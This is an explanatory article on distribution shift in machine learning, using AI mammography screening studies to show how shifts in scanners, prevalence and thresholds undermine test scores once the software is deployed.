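# Distribution shift in machine learning: from cancer detection in medical images to failure in open settings

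## What distribution shift is and why test scores can mislead

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a machine-learning system was trained on and the cases it is used on. The training distribution is the population that the training examples came from, with its own mix of ages, diseases, machines and so on. Developers usually test a system on further cases from that same population, so the score they publish measures its performance there. A hospital that buys the system has different patients and machines, and both change over the years.

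Breast screening is a clear example of the trouble this can cause. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on stored images from 115,973 women in the UK. The software detected 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) used a similar kind of AI software. They saw the call-back rate, the share of screened women asked to return for more tests, roughly triple after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting change in image sharpness as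 "hardly visible to the human eye".

### What a test score measures

Training, in the supervised learning behind these systems, is a search for a function f that turns an input x, such as an image, into a guess at the correct answer y, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A loss function L puts a number on how wrong each guess is, and the training procedure adjusts f to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

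average loss = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

A hospital cares about a model's expected loss on future patients, which nobody can compute. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that developers instead minimise the average loss on the training examples, assuming that future patients will come from the same population. The model can use any feature that lowers this average, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease. Such features include shortcuts, which predict the answer in the training data but have no stable link to it elsewhere.

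A flexible model can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, so developers hold back part of the data and measure the error there. This held-out test detects such overfitting well, but it cannot detect distribution shift, because developers normally split one sample at random into training and test sets, which gives both the same distribution. Internal validation, which uses new cases from the institutions that supplied the training data, has nearly the same weakness.

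External validation uses cases from other institutions and is a harder test, but Dockès and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere, every independently collected dataset will have too few of them. Dockès and colleagues also describe a 2017 contest, with a million-dollar prize, to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. In a hospital that does not select its patients this way, the winning model could mistake features of another disease for cancer.

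Training data also differs from later cases because it is older. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a mammogram ideally counts as normal only after a follow-up screen, so a training set is already a few years old when developers use it, and clinics have upgraded or replaced machines in the meantime. Once the system is running, its cases arrive without correct answers. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this makes its performance difficult or even impossible to assess.

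### What can change

Here p(x) is how often each input x occurs, p(y) is how often each answer y occurs, p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the common types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, to whom the same diagnostic logic applies. Under *prevalence shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of diseased and healthy cases, stays the same. The paper's example is a model trained when a disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. *Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x). New clinical guidelines may attach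 a different label to the same findings, or two hospitals may grade the same lesion on different scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to such differences in labelling, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

*Acquisition shift* comes from the device, its software or the imaging protocol. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a model is trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans and then used on images from ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) takes the typical view that scanner differences cause covariate shift, since the patients and their diseases are the same and only the images differ. This description is imperfect because, if a new scanner blurs fine detail, the same pixels no longer carry the same information about the disease, and p(y|x) also changes somewhat. Castro and colleagues avoid this problem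 by adding a variable z for the patient's true anatomy, so that acquisition shift becomes a change in p(x|z).

Prevalence shift also changes p(y|x). By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so when a disease becomes more common, a model should assign the same image a higher probability of disease.

The type of shift matters because the remedies differ, and the wrong one can do harm. According to Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, adjusting a model's outputs for a new prevalence is easy and often works, but may badly distort its probabilities if the cause is a new scanner. Harmonising the images helps with a new scanner but not with a change in prevalence. Both causes can change the model's outputs in much the same way. To separate them, the paper's method estimates the new prevalence, resamples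 the old data to match it, and then compares image features again. Any remaining difference must come from the images. In mammography tests with 250 new examinations at a time, comparing model outputs alone caught 25% of simulated changes in the mix of scanners, while comparing features from trained image encoders caught at least 80%.

### Scores, thresholds and prevalence

Most diagnostic models produce a score and flag every case above a threshold, also called the operating point. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases left unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is a separate property.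 A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% have the disease.

A model can keep one of these properties and lose another. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google software live at 12 London screening sites, its AUC was 0.98, the same as on comparable stored images. But with a threshold chosen on images from around 2016, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The software still ranked cases well, but the threshold no longer suited its scores, which the AUC alone would not have shown.

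Prevalence alone can change what a flag is worth, even with sensitivity and specificity fixed. Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 100,000 women of whom 0.8% have cancer, about the share of screen-detected cancers in the stored images that Kelly and colleagues used. The system flags 720 of the 800 women with cancer. It also flags 5% of the 99,200 without it, which is 4,960 women. So 720 of 5,680 flagged women, about 13%, have cancer. At a prevalence of 10% the same system flags 9,000 women with cancer and 4,500 without, and about 67% of its flags are right. In general:

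share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The 13% is close to what happens in practice. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports that 12.8% of call-backs by human readers led to a cancer. Because prevalence among the called-back women was above 10%, the formula predicts that at least two-thirds of the AI's flags in this group would be correct. At a sensitivity of 91%, only 16.5% were. Readers had called back the healthy women in this group because something on their images looked suspicious, so p(x|y) was different as well as p(y), and the AI could not reach a specificity of 95%. The formula is correct when only prevalence changes, but other things often change with it.

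When only prevalence has changed, the correction is simple. Suppose developers train on equal numbers of cancers and normal cases, as they often do when a disease is rare, and the model gives an image a 90% probability of cancer, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population with 0.8% prevalence, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.008/0.992, and the probability drops to about 7%. People often skip this step. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) reviewed 53 papers that used the same public medical datasets as they did and found only one that mentioned recalibration. In their own experiments on 30 classification tasks, calibration worsened as the class frequencies moved away from those in development, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Without recalibration, accuracy in the simulated deployment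 differed from the development score by as much as 18 percentage points. The AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, stayed reliable.

### Why there is no guarantee without assumptions

Two functions can agree on every training input and disagree everywhere else. More data from the same source will not show which is right. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*.

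A simple version of the construction places points along a line at small, equal steps. The training cases are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0. The new cases are the even-numbered points, and the learning algorithm receives their positions but not their labels. The even points could all be labeled 1 or all be labeled 0, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Whatever function it returns, the error rates on the new points under these two labelings add up to 1, so under at least one of them the function is wrong on at least half of the new points. Covariate shift holds under both labelings, since no point changes its label, and the two sets of positions can be arbitrarily close together.

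Nobody expects breast cancers to alternate like this, and models trained in one hospital often work in the next. But they work because of some fact about the world, such as tumours looking much alike on both hospitals' machines, and the training data alone cannot establish that fact. Castro and colleagues likewise conclude that medical imaging models are not guaranteed to work under kinds of variation missing from their training data.

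### Importance weighting and the need for overlap

If the new population is a different mix of the same sorts of cases, there is a standard repair. Call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that cases rare in training but common in use count for more. An input turns up in training with frequency p_source(x), the denominator cancels that frequency, and the weighted average estimates the expected loss on the target, provided p(y|x) is the same in both. With 80% men in the training data and 50% in the target population, each man gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

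If the training data include no women, the weight for women has a zero in its denominator, and there are no examples to apply it to. Dockès and colleagues use this case, a predictor of heart failure built from data on men, to show where importance weighting stops working. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that when the target contains cases the source never produces, the weighted loss strictly underestimates the true expected loss of every classifier, because it omits the loss on the missing cases.

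Very little overlap between the source and target populations can be nearly as bad as none. *Mandoline* (2021) describes a simulation with 10,000 points from each population, in which very few source points resembled the target. Those few received very large weights, and the weighted estimate was further off than one that ignored the shift.

Even when the training and test data overlap well, the benefit of weighting depends on the model. Dockès and colleagues predicted whether participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, were smokers, training on one age group and testing on another. Weighting helped a simple linear model but hurt a more flexible one, which had performed better without it. For deep networks, the effect may be temporary. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicated an earlier finding that weights matter early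 in training and then lose influence.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Theory can still state what would have to be true for a model to carry over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in a given class of classifiers,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.

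The source error is the error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates. The divergence d depends on the class of classifiers. Two classifiers in the class may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. It can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs; the worse that classifier does, the smaller the divergence. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier in the class for which that sum is lowest.

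The proof combines three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is within ½d of their disagreement rate on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Together, these inequalities show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

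Computing λ requires the error of h* on the target, which can't be measured without the missing target labels. In the example of the odd and even points, the source error for simple threshold classifiers is zero and the divergence is tiny in both worlds. But λ is 0 in the world where the even points are labelled 0 and close to 1 in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds.

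The divergence can also make the bound useless. If some pair of classifiers in the class disagrees on all the new hospital's images and on none of the old hospital's, half the divergence is 1, and the bound permits any error rate. This is a real worry with large neural networks. The error rate at the new hospital can be measured more directly with labelled cases from there, but these accumulate slowly for a rare disease. In the live trial by Kelly and colleagues, 73 of the 9,266 women had screen-detected cancer.

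### Anomaly detection and open settings

People sometimes use "anomaly detector" loosely for any software that finds disease in medical images. In the strict sense, an anomaly detector is a system that developers train on normal cases to flag departures from them. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes methods that learn a boundary around the normal samples, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) covers these along with generative models and methods that reconstruct the input.

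Most systems said to match or beat clinicians are anomaly detectors only in the loose sense. They are classifiers trained on images with known outcomes, including labelled cancers, as Mackenzie and colleagues describe for mammography AI. Under distribution shift, a classifier will still score an image unlike any cancer or normal case in its training data, and that score may well be low. A strict anomaly detector should flag the image, but it may also flag a healthy breast imaged on a machine with new software. Classifiers' success against radiologists is therefore poor evidence that a system can recognise unfamiliar images.

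An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training distribution in some stated way, such as coming from a new hospital or showing an unknown kind of object. In an *open setting*, nobody can list the kinds of input, and often the kinds of task, in advance. Mammography is varied but not open. Mackenzie and colleagues audited 498 machines in the UK and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. A developer could in principle test every model and version. But nobody can list everything a driverless car may meet on a public road or everything people may ask of a general-purpose assistant. Importance weighting fails in these open settings because the training data don't overlap enough with the new inputs. Statistical monitoring is of limited help because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the usual tests for shift give a positive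 result whether the new cases are a different mix of familiar kinds or include kinds that the training data never contained.

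## AI that reads screening mammograms as well as radiologists or better

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, because treatment works better when cancer is found early. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. Screening finds cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women.

In most European programmes, two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, UK centres send the case to arbitration to decide whether to call the woman back. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to call her back. The second reading finds many cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) studied four years of screening in one Danish region. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers found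 within two years, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%, with no loss of specificity.

Double reading also doubles the work. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK. The Danish Health Authority has recommended that AI replace the first reader if it proves good enough.

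### How four images become one score

A standard screening examination has four images: each breast from above, and each breast at an oblique angle from the side. Warren and colleagues describe how version 1.2 of Google's software turns them into one score:

1. A neural network takes in all four images and makes a prediction for the whole examination.
2. A second network looks for lesions in each image and draws a box around every suspicious area.
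3. A third network combines the boxes with the features that the first network computed, and gives each box a score.
4. The highest box score becomes the woman's score. If it is above the threshold, the software flags her and shows readers the boxes that exceeded it.

Google's developers trained these networks on images from 76,142 women, 84% of them in the UK. Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, works similarly. It scores suspicious regions from 1 to 98 and calculates a score for the whole examination from the highest of these.

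Taking the maximum means one suspicious area is enough for a flag. That makes sense for cancer, but if the software boxes a harmless spot in a woman who has a tumour elsewhere, the examination still counts as a detected cancer. At two NHS services where experts had marked the tumours, Kelly and colleagues found the software flagged 61% of the women with cancer but correctly located 55% of the lesions.

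### Google's software against the first reader

An earlier version of this software drew wide attention in 2020. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) reported that it produced fewer false positives than human readers, by 5.7 percentage points on American images and 1.2 on British ones. American programmes mostly use a single reader, and the American dataset was enriched, meaning it held a larger share of cancers than a real screening population.

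The retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues is larger and closer to practice. They selected 25,000 women from each of five NHS services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016, and followed them for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. After exclusions, about 116,000 women remained, 2,001 of them with cancer. The software had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54% against 44%) but slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The difference in specificity was within the five-point margin the team had set in advance.

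The software flagged about 65 of every 1,000 women, and the first reader flagged about 55. The ten extra flags included roughly two more cancers and eight more false alarms, so part of the software's advantage comes from a lower threshold for flagging. Kelly and colleagues suggest, based on a post hoc analysis, that detection would have stayed competitive at a stricter threshold matched to the readers' specificity.

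The software did best on women attending for the first time. It flagged fewer of them than the first reader (7.1% compared with 11.8%) and found slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, it flagged more than the readers did. Human readers can compare a new mammogram with the previous one, which this software does not use, but they lose that advantage at a first screening.

### Why the same software scores 54% and 91%

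The sensitivity of 54% is lower than the 80% or 90% in other studies because Kelly and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after a screen judged normal, and cancers found only at the next round.

| When the cancer came to light | Women | Share the software had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screen itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screens | 336 | 25.0% |
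| At the next screen, about three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by the number of women. If only the first row counts, the sensitivity is 91.3%.

But the first row counts only cancers that human readers found, so the screening programme scores 100% by definition and no software could beat it. The longer follow-up also counts cancers that the readers missed, so software can score higher than the programme, which found 876 of 2,001 cancers, or 44%.

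The 25% calls for some caution, because the software also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer and would have flagged about that share of the future cancers by chance. Most of the 25% still seems to reflect something visible in the images, since the software marked the correct breast in 88% of the flagged interval cancers, though it marked the exact lesion in only 58%. Nobody acted on these flags, so we don't know how many of the cancers further tests would have found at the time.

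### When people have the last word

Warren and colleagues tested how readers would respond to such flags. For 50,000 women from two London centres, they compared the original pair of human readers with a pair made up of the first reader and Google's software. Then 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it.

Before arbitration, the first reader or the software flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers flagged. The arbitrators dismissed most of these flags, which reduced the figures to 8.8% with the software and 5.9% without it. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The software was an adequate substitute for the second reader, but it did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

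The arbitrators wrongly overruled the software on 93 women with cancer. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of them, and the software had failed to locate it in 36 of those 84, so an arbitrator checking the software's boxes had good reason to reject its finding. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, and the arbitrators may have seen no change since the last one. They were right far more often than wrong, and dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms.

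Live use at another screening centre had similar results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes software that served as an extra reader and flagged 1,345 examinations for further review. Readers called back 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the flagged examinations after looking at earlier mammograms.

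The clearer gain in the London study was reduced labour. Total reading time fell by an estimated 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at the first. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) simulated the same substitution on 275,900 examinations from two countries. Arbitrations rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the human workload still fell by at least 30%.

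### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in a working screening programme comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 105,900 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

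*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported MASAI's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed only to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The upper end of the interval, 1.18, is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

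The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers, 82 with AI against 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients, but the trial has not reported whether fewer women die.

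The results on detection and workload are much firmer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without many more false alarms.

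Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The trial calculated sensitivity as cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Almost all of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been detected at a later screen, after the two-year follow-up, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which raises sensitivity without helping anyone. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel argues that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can settle the question.

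At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test AI as a replacement for radiologists. It also covered only one country, one AI product and, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes, one manufacturer's X-ray machines.

### Germany's PRAIM study and the problem of pooling

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, which covered more than four times as many women, 461,818 at 12 German sites, but did not assign them at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in a viewer with AI. The software tagged examinations as normal if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist passed an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.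 Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues report that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, with a slightly lower call-back rate. The raw figures are 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference comes from a statistical adjustment. There was good reason to adjust, because the AI group had more easy cases and fewer cancers to find. The software rated 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53% in the control group. The team estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, based on who read it and how the software rated it, and gave the most weight to those about equally likely to be in either group.

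Ciurescu and colleagues object that radiologists who opted for AI may differ from those who did not. The adjustment partly addresses this because it accounts for who read each examination, and most radiologists contributed to both groups. It can't account for other reasons a radiologist had for opening a particular case with AI, such as having more time that day. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can work across many sites and machines, but its 17.6% is less reliable than MASAI's 29%, even though PRAIM was much bigger.

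The same problem affects the wider literature. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies and found a 22% increase in detection, with a confidence interval of 8% to 37%. The three randomised or paired prospective studies found a 13% increase, with an interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The weaker designs thus produced the larger and more precise estimate, the pattern confounding would produce.

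Ciurescu and colleagues also pooled 14 studies of AI working alone, with 1.2 million examinations, and found an average AUC of 0.89. The confidence interval, 0.858 to 0.915, shows how precisely the studies estimate that average. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital about to buy a system because it estimates where the result of one new study would fall. It runs from 0.731, worse than a typical radiologist, to 0.960. Neither the year of publication nor the use of enriched datasets explained any of this spread. The averages for sensitivity and specificity are even harder to interpret because the studies set their thresholds by different rules, and two of them tuned the threshold on their test data. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a pooled figure cannot replace a local test.

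### Which readers does AI outperform?

AI's most impressive results come from reader studies, in which radiologists read a test set outside normal practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI alone reached a pooled AUC of 0.87 in such studies, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. When AI was compared with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well.

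AI alone does worse than radiologists in some real populations. Elhakim and colleagues ran Transpara, the product later used in MASAI, on 257,671 mammograms from a Danish region. With a threshold set to match the first reader's specificity, it caught 58.6% of the cancers, compared with 63.7% for the first reader. With a threshold set to match the first reader's sensitivity, it would have called back 48% more women. One of the studies that Ciurescu and colleagues pooled found a wider gap, with an AUC of 0.83 for the software and 0.93 for the radiologists who read the same screens.

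These retrospective comparisons are somewhat biased against AI. If only the software flags a woman, nobody examines her further, so if she has a tumour that isn't diagnosed during the follow-up period, the correct flag is counted as a false alarm. The screen-detected cancers are also all ones that radiologists found. Still, the Danish result shows that software that outperforms the first reader in five NHS services may not do so elsewhere.

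The same software did better as part of a team. Elhakim and colleagues simulated a programme in which it replaced the first reader, using the stricter of the two thresholds. Sensitivity was 74.6%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary double reading, a difference that chance could explain. The software alone did worse than the first reader and missed some cancers that the reader had caught, but it caught more of the interval cancers, and the second reader caught many of the cancers it missed.

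All these figures apply only to the examinations the researchers kept. The Danish study dropped 5% of mammograms, and Warren and colleagues dropped nearly 9% of women, mostly because the software could not accept their images. Kelly and colleagues also replaced most women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy. They acknowledge that this may have removed women who struggle to attend regularly, so the results may not hold for those women.

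On suitable images, good AI systems read mammograms about as well as one radiologist and sometimes better, but the evidence doesn't show that AI outperforms radiologists in general. Used alongside radiologists, these systems can greatly reduce the amount of human reading without making a screening programme less accurate. In the one large randomised trial, using them this way also increased the number of cancers found.

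### Why screening suits AI

Much of this success depends on how screening programmes work, because they keep the cases the software reads close to its training distribution and limit the harm from its errors.

Screening mammograms follow a fixed format. Google's software accepts only examinations with exactly four views, and it rejects those that show breast implants or include images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. Simple rules apply these limits before the network produces a score, so the network doesn't have to detect these unsuitable images itself. The rules don't cover everything, and the X-ray machines and their software can still change. The software's task is also always the same, to judge whether a woman needs further tests for breast cancer. It doesn't have to recognise any other disease or recommend a treatment.

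The population is well defined too. Programmes invite women by age, and the NHS studies left out those who attend special screening because they are at high risk. Cancer is therefore rare and occurs at a fairly predictable rate, which limits prevalence shift. Kelly and colleagues tested the software in the same national programme that had supplied most of its training images. They had to replace some women at two of the five services because the developers had already used their images to train the software or set its threshold. For those services, the test was closer to internal than external validation, so good results are less surprising.

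Screening also produces outcomes that developers can use as training labels and hospitals can use to check the software. Biopsies confirm the cancers, registries record those that appear between screens, and most healthy women come back for another mammogram. Complete outcomes take years to collect.

Finally, a person can take over. If the software rejects an examination, two human readers can handle it as before. If it flags a healthy woman, arbitrators will usually dismiss the flag. An arbitration reading takes 132 seconds on average, according to Kelly and colleagues.

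## The same kind of system after a change of X-ray machine

The women, views and disease in a screening programme stay much the same from year to year, but the X-ray machines change. Hospitals replace them, and manufacturers update the software that turns the raw X-ray signal into the picture a radiologist reads. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, AI companies mostly build their products on these processed pictures, because hospitals rarely keep the raw data. An update meant to make images look better to radiologists can therefore cause an acquisition shift for the AI.

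### The Aberdeen study

De Vries and colleagues tested Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on routine screening examinations from the region around Aberdeen, Scotland. They had 55,916 examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, all from five Hologic machines of the same model, the Selenia Dimensions. At the start, the team knew of no differences between the machines. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

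Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and the vendor's standard threshold was 0.1117. The AUC was excellent, at 0.95. At the standard threshold, Mia flagged 97.3% of the screen-detected cancers, but also 47.7% of all the women, or about 26,700. The screening service had called back 2,774 women (5.0%).

The team gave the vendor 16,204 of the examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, to set a threshold for the site, and the vendor chose 0.2938. The team then plotted the call-back rate month by month and found that it had jumped suddenly for four of the machines, each at a different time. Mia had stayed the same throughout, but the image files showed that these four machines had received a software update, from version 1.7 to version 1.8, at the times of the jumps.

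Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month on images from version 1.7, and between 23.8% and 38.6% on images from version 1.8. The first human reader's monthly rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the update and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. The readers' sensitivity and specificity both rose slightly, so no one could have detected the problem with the AI from the human results.

The vendor then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The examinations from after the update included so few cancers that the team had to supply 35 more from one of the machines. The team tested these thresholds on the 45,444 examinations the vendor had not used for calibration, which included 303 screen-detected cancers.

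| | Women flagged | Share of all women | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, standard threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | about 2,450 | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds removed about 16,000 flags, but Mia also flagged 21 fewer cancers. It flagged 91.4% of the screen-detected cancers, more than the first reader, but it still flagged more than twice as many women. It also flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers, compared with about 18 expected by chance. Mia's call-back rate still varied between the five machines by more than chance would explain.

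### Why the ranking survived and the threshold did not

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an update turns every score s into g(s), where g is an increasing function. A woman who scored higher than another before the update still does, so the AUC doesn't change. But a fixed threshold t now flags everyone whose old score was above g⁻¹(t). If the update raises scores, g⁻¹(t) is lower than t, so keeping the threshold at t has the same effect as lowering it to g⁻¹(t) on the old images.

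The two Aberdeen thresholds give a rough idea of g. The vendor chose them to keep the call-back rate stable, so a score of 0.27 before the update meant about the same as 0.43 after it. A real update will not shift every image's score by the same rule, and some women will change places in the ranking. This can't have happened much in Aberdeen, because the AUC was 0.95 with images from both versions mixed together.

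So many women are affected because nearly all the women screened are healthy. Most cancers score well above any sensible threshold, while many healthy women score not far below it. Lowering the threshold therefore catches few extra cancers and adds thousands of false alarms. One flag in 21 was for a screen-detected cancer with the separate thresholds, compared with one in 74 with the standard threshold.

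### London, seven years after the calibration images

Google's software had the same problem when Kelly and colleagues ran it at two London screening services from November 2023 to February 2024, without affecting anyone's care. Its old thresholds made it flag more than twice as many women as the first readers did, although its AUC had not fallen.

The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so they used the call-back rate as a stand-in and aimed to bring it within two percentage points of the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. With new thresholds, the rate fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and from 12.3% to 10% at the other, which was still more than five points above the readers'.

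The Selenia Dimensions, the same model of machine as in Aberdeen, was probably part of the cause. In the team's older images, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on it and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. More services had the newer model by 2023. But the readers had also become more specific, especially at the second service, which widened the gap between them and the AI regardless of the images. The mix of women also varied from week to week, and more of them had cancer in the second period than in the first. All of these changes affect the call-back rate, so adjusting a threshold to match it may correct for the wrong thing. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate shifts, but think that large changes in the images may require retraining.

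### A shift that hides cancers

Scores can also fall. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme whose six sites used machines from three manufacturers. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The team first chose a single threshold of 23, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the images, and then chose a threshold for each machine in the same way.

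| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
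| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

At the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images and 2 of 20 on GE images. The average score was also about ten points lower on Philips images, even after the team adjusted for differences between the women, such as age and breast density.

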